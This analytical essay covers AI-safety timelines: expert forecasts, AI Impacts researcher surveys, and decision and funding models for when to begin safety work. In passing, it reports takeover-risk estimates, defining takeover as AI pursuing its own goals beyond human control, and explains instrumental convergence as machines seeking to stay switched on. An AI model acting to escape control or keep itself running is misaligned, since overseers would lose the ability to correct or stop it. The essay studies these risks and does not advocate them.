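LeCun doesn't seem to rely on a very long timeline. *Where is AI in 2026 and Where is it Going*, a June 2026 presentation, lists his estimate for human-level AI as "several years if not a decade", Hinton's as 5 to 20 years, and Bengio's as the 2030s or 2040s. If it reports their estimates correctly, the three men disagree much less about dates than about danger. LeCun expects the systems that reach human level to work differently from today's language models, and he thinks engineers can give them goals and safeguards that keep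 them under control. That is consistent with premises 2 and 3, and a shorter timeline is no reason for him to abandon either. The test of his position is whether he and others do the safety work once the design he is waiting for exists.

LeCun's standard of a system smarter than a house cat has become harder to apply, because AI systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month in autumn 2026. He was mainly thinking of how well animals learn about the physical world, and an AI could be worse than a cat at that and still be dangerous in other ways.

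Ng has also kept his view. He talked to Hinton and others in 2023 to understand their concern, and still could not see how AI would lead to human extinction. In his comparison with Mars, though, he had accepted that there might be a problem one day. The difference suggests that the distant date was never his only reason for not working on the problem.

Other people expect full automation to take longer but don't think preparation should wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast from late November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, twice the 10% that Fermi called remote. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%, but they still agreed that the world needed a serious plan.

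### Hinton and Christiano in late 2026

Hinton now treats the danger as urgent. In a BBC interview in September 2026, he called 10% a "not unreasonable" figure for the chance that AI wipes out humanity, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). At another event, he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within twenty years but added that "these numbers are all just gut feelings", according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*.

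Paul Christiano, who gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, never put off safety work. He helped develop the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, led OpenAI's work on making AI do what people intend, and then founded a non-profit to study the same problem. In 2016 he co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety, when many of his colleagues still thought it was too early to work on the subject. Semafor describes him as having long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people could make it safe.

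Paul Christiano's view of when AI could become dangerous has changed a great deal. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the danger had gone from "some hypothetical risk at some point in the future" to a severe one over the next 6 to 12 months. He saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Scott, 2026) reports that he called October's surge of mathematical results an "extremely alarming warning shot" for many people. He asked what would happen if the same thing occurred in machine learning, because AI that improves AI could speed up everything else.

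Christiano's figures for the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can't stop them, need careful reading:

| When | Period | Estimate | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | One year | 4% | All things considered |
| September 2026 | Three years | 15% | All things considered |
| 9 November 2026 | Three years | "Something like a coin flip" | Development continues as rapidly as possible |
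| 16 November 2026 | One year | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | All things considered |
| 16 November 2026 | One year | "Significantly more" than 10% | Developers take no precautions that slow them down much |

The September figures come from Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), and the coin flip from Wells's *Driverless* (2026). The coin flip assumes the fastest possible development and the earlier 15% does not, so comparing them doesn't show that he became far more worried in two months. Even the later one-year figure could be consistent with 4%, which is four times 1% but only two and a half times smaller than 10%.

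*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a new member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, speaking for himself, wants companies to act on the shorter timeline. He thinks AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which might take 6 to 12 months. Otherwise, if a company slowed down for safety, a rival could steal its methods and carry on.

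Hinton voiced a similar worry in 2023, telling reporters that the danger was "close enough that we ought to be working very hard right now". But he called a pause in development "utterly unrealistic" because China would not stop. He wanted companies to keep building AI and spend comparable resources on making it safe. Once a hazard looks close, people can no longer justify delay by saying it is too far off, but they can say that their rivals won't wait. That may be true, and it is also what the incentive explanation predicts people will say.

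Christiano admitted that few people share his view about stopping work on algorithms. He thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but he did not say how many of them agreed.

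## Surveys of AI researchers as forecasts shortened

The famous researchers who changed their minds in 2023 were a few people in a field of many thousands. Katja Grace, who wrote the Asilomar conference case study, and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed a much larger group. They asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Forecasts shortened over that time, so the answers give a rough test of whether researchers put off safety work because advanced AI seemed far away.

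### How the surveys worked

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported on the first survey, which 352 people answered. The second, in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, had 738 respondents, and the third, in October 2023, had 2,778. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares all three. Between 15% and 21% of the people invited took part each time. The invitations were vague about the subject so that people with strong views on it would not be especially likely to reply.

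The main forecast was for high-level machine intelligence, the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents estimated when such machines would be feasible, even if nobody chose to use them. Each person gave three pairs of dates and probabilities. The survey team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. A smaller group made the same kind of forecast for the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

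| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the last two rows should nearly match, but in 2023 they were 69 years apart. Smaller changes in wording also affected the answers. Half the respondents said how many years it would take to reach a given probability, and the other half gave a probability for a given year. In 2023 the first group's even-odds date for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away, and the second group's was 34. The gap was also 17 years in 2022, when *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported figures of 29 and 46.

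Both of these gaps are larger than the 13-year fall between 2022 and 2023. The fall is probably real, because the researchers used the same wordings both times, and even the slower group in 2023 gave a shorter wait than the whole 2022 sample. But people whose forecasts double when the question changes may not have a settled timeline to plan around. In 2016 a third of respondents said they had given little or very little thought to when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. If those people were doing no safety work, it was probably not because they had thought carefully and concluded that the technology was far away.

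### Important, but not more valuable today

All three surveys included an extract from Stuart Russell's 2014 essay, in which he argued that a capable machine may push anything omitted from its objective to an extreme. Respondents rated how important and difficult this problem was, and how valuable it was to work on it "today, compared to other problems in AI".

The table gives their answers as percentages. The 2022 percentages come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). For 2023, Grace and her colleagues printed only four of the percentages and showed the rest in a chart.

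| Question | Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | Not a real problem | 11 | 4 | |
| | Not an important problem | 19 | 14 | |
| | Moderately important | 31 | 24 | |
| | Very important | 34 | 37 | 41 |
| | Among the most important in the field | 5 | 21 | 13 |
| Value of working on it today | Much less than other problems | 22 | 10 | |
| | Less | 41 | 30 | |
| | The same | 28 | 33 | |
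| | More | 7 | 19 | |
| | Much more | 1 | 8 | |
| Difficulty | Much easier than other problems | 7 | 5 | |
| | Easier | 19 | 9 | |
| | The same | 42 | 29 | |
| | Harder | 23 | 31 | 36 |
| | Much harder | 10 | 26 | 21 |

Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, 54% of respondents called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

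Some of these people were postponing in the strict sense, because they accepted that the problem was important but thought other work was more valuable for now. In 2016, 70% thought the problem at least moderately important and 63% thought working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems, so at least 33% must have held both views. The same calculation for 2022 gives at least 22%. The true overlap could be much larger, but it could consist entirely of people who thought the problem only moderately important.

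Researchers can rate the problem "as valuable as other problems" without wanting to postpone it, since a field with many important problems can't put every one of them first. The survey also didn't ask people why they rated today's work as they did. Many may have believed premise 2 of the case for waiting, that the dangerous system will differ from today's. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. Someone who believes this might expect safety work on current systems to be wasted, however far away they think AGI is.

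The difficulty ratings are harder to reconcile with waiting, because a more difficult problem probably takes longer to solve, which is a reason to start earlier. But a researcher might think a very hard problem is hopeless until someone invents better tools, and take the same rating as a reason to work on something else.

In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), 74 respondents described what they thought were the most important misunderstandings behind public concern about AI. The most common specific answer, given by 13 of them, was that people underestimate how far away AGI is. Eleven said that people wrongly expect AI to control humans or come into conflict with them, which denies the danger rather than placing it far in the future.

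### Did concern rise as the date came closer?

If distance was holding researchers back, their support for safety work should have grown most when their forecasts shortened most. The share who said society should prioritise AI safety research "more" or "much more" than it did at the time rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, while the date by which they forecast a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved by only a year. Between 2022 and 2023, that date moved 13 years earlier, but the share rose only to 70%.

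The even-odds date drew closer by more than the change in calendar dates, because time also passed between surveys. It was 45 years away in 2016, 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. A hyperbolic discounter with a k of 0.25 would give a harm at those distances about 8%, 10% and 14% of its full weight. That weight rises by a fifth from 2016 to 2022 and by nearly half from 2022 to 2023, so if researchers discount this way, support for safety work should have risen more in the second period.

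Other measures fit the simple story even less well. Between 2016 and 2022, support for safety research grew while forecasts for the full automation of labour moved 26 years later. Between 2022 and 2023, when both kinds of forecast shortened, the share of respondents who called Russell's problem at least very important fell from 58% to 54%. The average probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, fell from 14% to 9%, its 2016 level.

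Something other than the date must explain most of the change between 2016 and 2022. Researchers may have seen more clearly what safety work would involve because large language models gave them real systems to study. The share who rated work on Russell's problem as more valuable than other work rose from 8% to 27% over those six years, which fits this explanation. But researchers may also have found the subject more respectable once well-known people and laboratories took it up. The surveys provide no way to separate these two causes.

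### Why the test is weak

Each question went to only some of the respondents. The one about prioritising safety went to 167 people in 2016, 263 in 2022 and 1,329 in 2023. If these groups were random samples of the field, the true rise from 2016 to 2022 was probably between 10 and 28 percentage points, while the change from 2022 to 2023 could have been anywhere from a 4-point fall to an 8-point rise. The surveys therefore rule out a second jump as large as the first, but shorter forecasts could still have had a modest effect.

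The question also asked respondents to compare safety research with "how much it is currently prioritized", and that was changing. Someone who always thought that a tenth of AI research should be about safety would answer "more" until it reached a tenth, and then "about the same". If safety research was growing in 2023, steady support for "more" could mean that researchers wanted a higher level of it than before.

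Different people answered each year. The 2022 survey covered two conferences, and the 2023 survey added three more and a journal. The additions probably made little difference, because in 2023 people who had published at the original two conferences gave nearly the same answers as everyone else. Rapid turnover in the field is a bigger problem. Half the 2023 respondents had worked in their area of AI for five years or less, so many of them were not yet researchers in 2016. Support for safety could have risen because newcomers brought different views, even if nobody changed their mind.

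Averages can also hide a link between timelines and concern. If forecasts shortened mainly among people who already supported safety research, total support would hardly change. It would also stay flat if some people became more worried as the date approached while others were reassured by using a better model. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare each person's timeline with their own level of concern.

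### Evidence about individuals

Survey respondents' timelines differed by where they had studied. In 2016, those who had taken their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had taken it in North America expected it in 74. By 2023 the difference was smaller, but the group who had studied in Asia still expected it about 11 years sooner than everyone else.

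If shorter timelines cause concern, the Asian group should have been more worried. It was more worried about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, giving it a median probability of 10% in 2023, compared with 5% for Europeans and North Americans. But on the more general question about the effects of high-level machine intelligence, Asian and North American respondents both gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad outcome, and the Asian group was slightly more hopeful of an extremely good one. Researchers from different continents differ in many ways besides their timelines, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

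People who had thought more about the question gave a median 9% chance of extinction, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. This difference is also hard to interpret, because thinking about a danger may make people worry, but worried people also have more reason to think about it.

Following the same people over time would be a better test. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2019 survey that went back to the 2016 respondents. The survey changed the wording of many questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence, and AI Impacts warns that much of the data is not directly comparable. In 2022 AI Impacts again contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 surveys, and repeated the questions they had seen before. If the people whose timelines had shortened most had also become most supportive of safety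 work, that would be much better evidence than the averages.

The anonymised answers from 2023 are public and could support a small experiment. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to give either dates or probabilities, which made one group's stated timelines half as long as the other's. If the group with shorter timelines was also more in favour of safety research, simply stating a nearer date might raise concern. Menon and Zhang found little effect when they gave members of the public different dates, but the survey respondents produced the forecasts themselves.

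### "Too far away to be worth worrying about"

Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked about postponement more directly than anyone else. He surveyed 111 people, mostly academic researchers, and defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. Of the respondents, 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Safety researchers mostly disagreed, while academics were slightly more likely to agree than disagree.

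In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both. Some of them may have accepted that the risks mattered but put off worrying about them because they thought AGI was too distant. Others may have been thinking of catastrophes that AI could cause well before AGI, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

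Field found that people who agreed AGI was too far away also tended to have other doubts about the danger. People who think AI will be an obedient tool have little reason to ask when it will arrive, and "too far away" may be the easiest of their objections to state. If they came to expect AGI sooner, they would still have their other objections.

O'Donovan's team found a related pattern in a survey of 4,260 people who had published AI papers, of whom 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Asked for their single biggest worry about AI, 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or the difficulty of controlling AI, compared with 1% of those who did not. Someone can think AGI inevitable without expecting it soon, so this compares people who accept the premise of the danger with people who reject it. Those who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to want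 AI developed as quickly as possible, so believing in powerful AI seems to make some researchers more worried and others more eager to build it.

### What worried researchers more

Only 3% of the 3,718 people who answered that question named existential risk, meaning a threat of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The most common worries were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and lost jobs (7%). O'Donovan's team collected the answers in June and July 2024 but didn't publish the result until March 2026.

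The 3% figure is low partly because the team sorted the answers into 51 categories, none of which held more than 11% of responses. Alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment were all counted separately from existential risk. Adding them to existential risk gives at most 12% of responses, and the true total may be lower because one answer could fall into several categories. That is still a small minority, but it is about as large as the biggest single category.

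O'Donovan and his co-authors criticise Grace's surveys for treating researchers as forecasters and asking them to put a probability on extinction. They think this hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are, and point out that the organisation behind the surveys focuses on existential risk. Their own question allows only one worry, so it doesn't show how likely researchers think extinction is. A researcher could give extinction a 5% chance and still be most worried about fake videos, which are already influencing people.

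The two sets of results are therefore compatible. In Grace's 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, but the spread of false information was the scenario that the largest share, 86%, thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. This seems to reflect premise 5 of the case for waiting, that present problems deserve the effort more. It could also be present bias, and we can't tell which from a list of worries.

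### Opinions and effort

The time researchers spend on safety would measure their commitment better than their opinions do, but the surveys offer only indirect evidence of it. In 2023, about 10% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them were among the 54% who called Russell's problem at least very important, they would make up only about a fifth of that group.

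Many of Field's respondents also knew little about safety research. About 63% had never heard the term "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name, and 58% said the same of "scalable oversight". Instrumental convergence is the idea that machines with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

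Field suggests that researchers may be sceptical because they don't know safety work. The people who knew least were the least worried, but the link was weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The ten or so safety researchers in the sample, who know the terms from their work, may account for part of that link. Most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

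People may also know little about a problem because they think it can wait and so see no reason to read about it. Field gave his respondents a short text, which for some was an extract from Russell's essay, and their opinions hardly changed. If ignorance were the main obstacle, the extract might have had more effect, although people learn little about a field from a few minutes' reading.

### Forecasts since 2023

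The 2023 survey is now a poor guide to what forecasters expect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND report that language models drafted and people checked. According to the report, in early 2026 prediction markets and models based on computing power gave central estimates for AGI in the 2030s, and some leaders of AI companies expected it within one to four years. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

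By November 2026 some individual forecasts, such as Christiano's, were even shorter. They come from people who follow the subject closely and use different definitions, so they aren't directly comparable with the results of Grace's surveys. But they suggest that a researcher who relied on the 2047 date in 2023 would have good reason to check it again.

Some of the surveys' forecasts have already proved inaccurate. In 2016 respondents gave even odds that AI would routinely prove publishable mathematical theorems within about 43 years, or by around 2059. In 2023 respondents still expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could routinely prove such theorems. AI systems then produced hundreds of mathematical results in autumn 2026. Anyone who had put off preparing for such systems because of the 2016 forecast had over three decades less than they expected, which is strong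 evidence against premise 4, that there will be time later.

Forecasts had also been too early. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks across the surveys and found that predictions for 15 of them had moved later since 2016. A researcher in 2022 who had seen those dates slip could reasonably have expected the more distant ones to slip too. This makes the delay easier to excuse, but it also shows that no one should have relied much on a single date.

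### Pace and competition

The surveys did not ask for reasons, so they can't show whether most researchers have changed their argument against slowing down from "too early" to "our rivals won't wait." But the 2023 survey did ask what rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and told them to assume that any change in pace would affect all projects equally.

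That instruction removes competition from the question, since nobody would fall behind by slowing down. Even so, only 35% of respondents in 2023 preferred slower progress, including 5% who wanted it much slower. Another 27% preferred the current speed, and 39% wanted faster progress. Fear of losing a race therefore cannot have been most respondents' only reason for carrying on.

Only 17% of Field's respondents agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time, and those in industry disagreed at least as strongly as the academics. But a company can value safety research and still avoid steps that might help a competitor. For example, Sarma and colleagues think that measuring how far AI has automated a laboratory's own research would give one of the best warnings of rapid progress. But they think laboratories may be reluctant to share the figures, or even collect them,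 unless others do the same.

A future survey could measure the effect of competition directly by asking half its respondents what pace they would prefer if every project slowed down together, and the other half what pace they would prefer for their own laboratory if its rivals did not slow down. If many more people in the first group chose to slow down, competition would be discouraging researchers from doing so. If the two groups gave about the same answers, researchers would have some other reason to keep going.

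## How to decide when to start safety work

Even researchers with no bias and no rivals would have to decide when to begin safety work. If they knew the work would take 15 years and the hazard would arrive in 40, they could safely wait 25 years. But nobody knows either number exactly, and accounting for that uncertainty changes the answer a great deal.

### A simple calculation

Suppose a dangerous technology has the same chance of arriving in every year until it comes, and an even chance of arriving within 40 years. The yearly chance is then about 1.7%. If people start safety work s years from now and its lead time is L years, they will be unprepared if the technology arrives before year s + L. The chance of this is

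1 − 2^(−(s + L)/40)

If preparation takes 15 years, people who start now have a 23% chance of being unprepared when the technology arrives, and people who start in ten years have a 35% chance. People who treat the 40-year estimate as a fixed date, and so wait 25 years to start, have a 50% chance.

Starting now instead of in ten years makes a difference only if the technology arrives between 15 and 25 years from now. Work begun at either time would be too late for an earlier arrival and ready for a later one. The technology has a 12% chance of arriving in that window, so starting now raises the chance of being ready by 12 percentage points.

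The decision therefore depends on the early part of the forecast, not its median. Someone else might also give a median of 40 years but be much more confident, with a bell curve that has a standard deviation of 5 years. On that forecast, the technology has about a 0.1% chance of arriving in the same ten years, so waiting adds almost no risk.

AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2060, but they also gave a 10% chance of it by 2029. By those estimates, a safety project that began in the summer of 2022 and took more than seven years had at least a 10% chance of finishing too late.

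Uncertainty about the lead time matters most to people who are confident about when the technology will arrive. Suppose the work is equally likely to take 5, 15 or 25 years. With the constant yearly chance of arrival, this uncertainty hardly changes the risk of starting now or in ten years. With the narrow bell curve for the arrival date, the added risk from waiting ten years rises from 0.1 to about 5 percentage points, because the work might be slow.

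The early part of the forecast deserves extra weight for another reason. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares safety work aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years with work aimed at AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. An extra year of work now adds relatively little if AI comes late, because many other people will have had time to work on the problem. If it comes early, only people working now can help.

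His first model compares work aimed at early AI with work aimed at late AI by multiplying three ratios. In this model, early AI is 0.22 times as likely as late AI, today's researchers are 1.5 times as good at seeing what would help with it, and the problem receives a tenth as much work in total, which makes each extra unit of work ten times as valuable. Together, these ratios make work aimed at early AI about three times as valuable. In his second model, work done today attracts more work later, and work aimed at late AI is about one and a half times as valuable as work aimed at early AI.

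The inputs were median guesses from five to eight of Cotton-Barratt's colleagues, whose guesses about the last ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30. The models are good enough to show that an unlikely early date may deserve as much effort as a likelier late one. Cotton-Barratt also saw that people might resist this because someone who spends twenty years preparing for a 1% chance will probably look foolish afterwards.

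### When waiting is better

This table changes one assumption at a time and gives the chance of being unprepared.

| Assumption | Start now | Start in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant yearly chance, median 40 years, lead time 15 years | 23% | 35% |
| Median of 100 years | 10% | 16% |
| Median of 10 years | 65% | 82% |
| Lead time of 2 years | 3% | 19% |
| Bell curve around 40 years, standard deviation 5 years | Almost 0 | 0.1% |
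| Waiting cuts the lead time from 15 years to 3 | 23% | 20% |

Waiting makes people safer only in the last row. In general, waiting a year reduces the risk only if it shortens the work by more than a year, for instance because someone invents a much better tool. With the bell curve, waiting adds so little risk that even a small reduction in the work would justify it.

A short lead time for safety work is a poor reason to delay it if the technology could arrive in any year. If the work takes two years and researchers wait ten to start, people are unprotected for twelve years, and most of that risk comes from the wait.

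Waiting can also be the better choice because of cost. In the original case, starting now lowers the chance of being unprepared by 12 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if the harm from being unprepared is more than about eight times the extra cost. If early work has only a one-in-ten chance of carrying over to the dangerous system, the harm must be about 80 times the cost. A small programme could still easily be worthwhile, but moving most of a field's researchers into safety work might not be, especially if their current work already prevents serious harm.

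### The option value of waiting

Economists have a more general argument for delay. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in work published the same year, found that uncertainty gives people a reason to hold back from a step they cannot undo, such as developing a natural area, if they may learn more later.

Suppose a dam would bring a net benefit of 60 if the valley it floods is ordinary and a net loss of 40 if the valley is precious, and that the two cases are equally likely. Building now is worth 10 on average. If a year's study would show which it is and the delay costs 5, waiting is worth 25 on average, because the builder will go ahead only if the valley is ordinary. If nobody would learn anything during the year, waiting would be worth only 5.

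Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied a similar idea to business investment in a 1994 book. A company that can't recover its money may do well to delay even a project that looks profitable. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) discusses how the two ideas are related. According to OECD guidance, both costs and benefits can be irreversible. Money spent on fishing boats, for example, is hard to recover because the boats are little use for anything else.

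A scientist who spends five years on a useless safety project can't get those years back. But the scientist can stop at any point, whereas people may be unable to recall a dangerous AI system once they have released it. The value of keeping options open is therefore a better argument for delaying the release than for delaying the research.

When to start also depends on how people learn. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that the 1974 result assumed information would arrive with time, whatever people decided about the development. Some knowledge about AI does arrive that way, because companies keep building new systems. Other knowledge, such as whether a particular safety method works, may come only from doing safety research.

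Even information that people will get without working for it is useful only if it comes early enough to act on. Suppose dangerous AI will have one of two equally likely designs, each of which needs its own 15-year safety project, and everyone will learn which design it is in ten years. Assume also that dangerous AI has a constant yearly chance of arriving, with a median arrival time of 40 years from now. People who guess the design now, and switch after ten years if they were wrong, have a 71% chance of finishing the right project in time, compared with 65% for people who wait to find out.

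If researchers can make only one attempt, guessing the design now gives them a 39% chance of success, and they should wait. Robin Hanson's advice to save resources until the design is clearer is strongest in this case. But waiting 40 years to learn the design would halve their chance of finishing in time, which would cancel the benefit of knowing it. If the median forecast for the technology's arrival were ten years away, they would have to learn the design within ten years for waiting to help. Shorter timelines therefore weaken the case for waiting, even if researchers today know no more about the design.

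### Waiting for an alarm

Many people who put off safety work expect to start once it is clear that the technology is close. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, published in October 2017, Yudkowsky argued that this would never become clear. He began with a 1968 experiment by psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time.

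He thought the students were afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm would have prevented that fear. He gave several reasons why AGI would have no equivalent of a fire alarm.

A breakthrough can still look distant to its inventors shortly before they make it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. People outside the leading project know even less. Researchers also tend to judge the remaining distance by how hard their work feels with current tools. Yudkowsky estimated that one computer science graduate could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier.

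He also described a conference panel where most of the experts agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He argued that if they knew too little to rule things out for two years, they could not be confident in predictions about decades.

The essay's historical examples are weak evidence by themselves, because it uses only inventions that arrived suddenly. But it claims only that experts say a technology is fifty years away whether or not that is true, so their estimate tells us little. One reader of the essay compares this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a one. The expected wait is always 20 rolls, even just before the last one. If a technology has a constant yearly chance of arriving, and the median wait is 40 years, it stays at 40 years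 until the technology arrives. Someone who plans to start safety work when the median falls to 15 years would never start.

Grace (2021) disagrees with Yudkowsky about how people come to act. She points out that people often ignore real fire alarms, and that few hazards have had an alarm in Yudkowsky's sense. People became concerned about the ozone layer and recombinant DNA because evidence accumulated, people argued about it, and a few individuals risked embarrassment early. She accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people too slow to act. She advises correcting for that bias when judging the evidence, and not rushing to act merely because no alarm will come.

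Events since then fit Grace's account of how concern grows. Forecasts shortened, and Hinton and Bengio spoke out, even though there was no single signal that everyone accepted. But Yudkowsky was right that people would keep disputing the signs, as LeCun's disagreement with Hinton and Bengio shows. Gradually rising concern also helps only if enough people act at least one lead time before the hazard arrives.

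People can decide in advance which advances should prompt them to start safety work. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni suggested watching for "canaries", advances that would give early warning of human-level AI. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post about his proposal, objects that there may be too little time between the canaries and AGI. A better plan would name the advance, the work that should then begin, and how long that work would take. For people who mean to start later, Yudkowsky suggests spending a couple of hours every six months on the best safety plan they can devise with current methods, and publishing it. He had noticed that donors who promised to give "next year" were often still promising it a year later, as naive procrastinators do.

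### How quickly to spend money

Funders have to decide how much to spend each year as well as when to start. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled a single funder who controls all the money a community of donors has set aside for AI risk. The funder can pay for safety research or influence over AI developers, or invest the money and spend it later. The funder tries to maximise the chance that AGI turns out well.

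The main inputs are a forecast, the difficulty of making AI safe, the return on investments, and how fast research and influence lose their value. In the standard case, the funder has $4 billion, which grows by 20% a year at first and 8.5% later. Research loses about 3% of its value each year, while influence loses half its value in under three years.

Diminishing returns make it hard to catch up after a late start. Cook and Corlouer assumed that doubling a year's research spending would produce only 1.23 times as much research. On that assumption, spreading a budget evenly over ten years produces about five times as much research as spending it all in one year, if we ignore interest and research going out of date. A funder would need more than 2,000 times the normal annual budget to do ten years' research in one year. This counts against premise 4 of the case for waiting, that there will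 be time to do the work later.

The table shows the best average spending rate for 2022 to 2030, as a percentage of the funder's capital per year. The article's figures for two of the hard cases vary slightly from place to place.

| Difficulty of making AI safe | Median date 2030 | Median date 2040 | Median date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

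Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders, who were spending at most 3% a year, should be spending at least 5%, and up to 35% in some cases. The fastest rates and some of the slowest both apply when the problem is hard. A funder with little time has to spend quickly to have any chance of success, but one with more time may do better to save, because small sums achieve little until they add up to enough to make success likely.

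These results assume that the funder gets no late warning that would let it spend its remaining money just before AGI arrives. A six-month warning, during which the funder could spend a tenth of the money, would improve the outcome by 36%. How a warning should affect earlier spending is less clear. The main text reports that including a warning raises the best spending rate, but an appendix suggests that leaving the warning out raises it.

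The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook wrote that he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". When he later let nearly all of them vary at random, the best fixed spending rate was 4–6% a year, still above what funders were spending. The model also leaves out safety research that other people pay for, which would matter most if AI took a long time to arrive.

The standard case for saving omits the risk that the money will not be there when funders want it. More than half of the donors' estimated capital belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed a few weeks after the article appeared.

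Michael Dickens, who writes about charitable giving, had built a simpler model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*. In it, a funder decides once a decade how much to spend, without knowing how much research will be enough. If the median AI timeline is around 2050, the best spending rate peaks at 3% a year. If the median is ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade. If it is 100 years away, the funder should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

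Dickens's rates are lower partly because money left over after AGI arrives still has value in his model. In an earlier draft it had none, and the best rates were much higher. He also assumed that funders can turn money into research instantly and on any scale, which he acknowledged was unrealistic. This assumption removes lead time, one of the main reasons to start early. His 50-year wait is therefore weak support for postponing research that needs years of training and experiment.

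### Better forecasts and shorter ones

If the right rate of spending depends so much on the date, improving the forecast first might seem sensible. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated how much this would help. A funder who went from being nearly certain of a forecast with a median of 2039 to being nearly certain of one with a median of 2027 could improve the outcome by about 40% by changing the spending plan. After the opposite change in forecast, a new plan could improve it by about 20%.

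A small change in a funder's confidence in the short forecast, such as from 40% to 60%, would hardly require a change of plan. Funders were also spending less than even the longer forecast justified, so they could increase their spending without settling the disagreement about dates.

All these models used forecasts that now look long. The shortest median was eight years in Cook and Corlouer's main results and ten in Dickens's. By 2025 the Metaculus median was about six years, and some forecasts since then, such as Christiano's, have been much shorter. Nearer dates raise the best rate of spending in both models, but the exact percentages are no longer reliable because the available money and the number of people working on AI have also changed.

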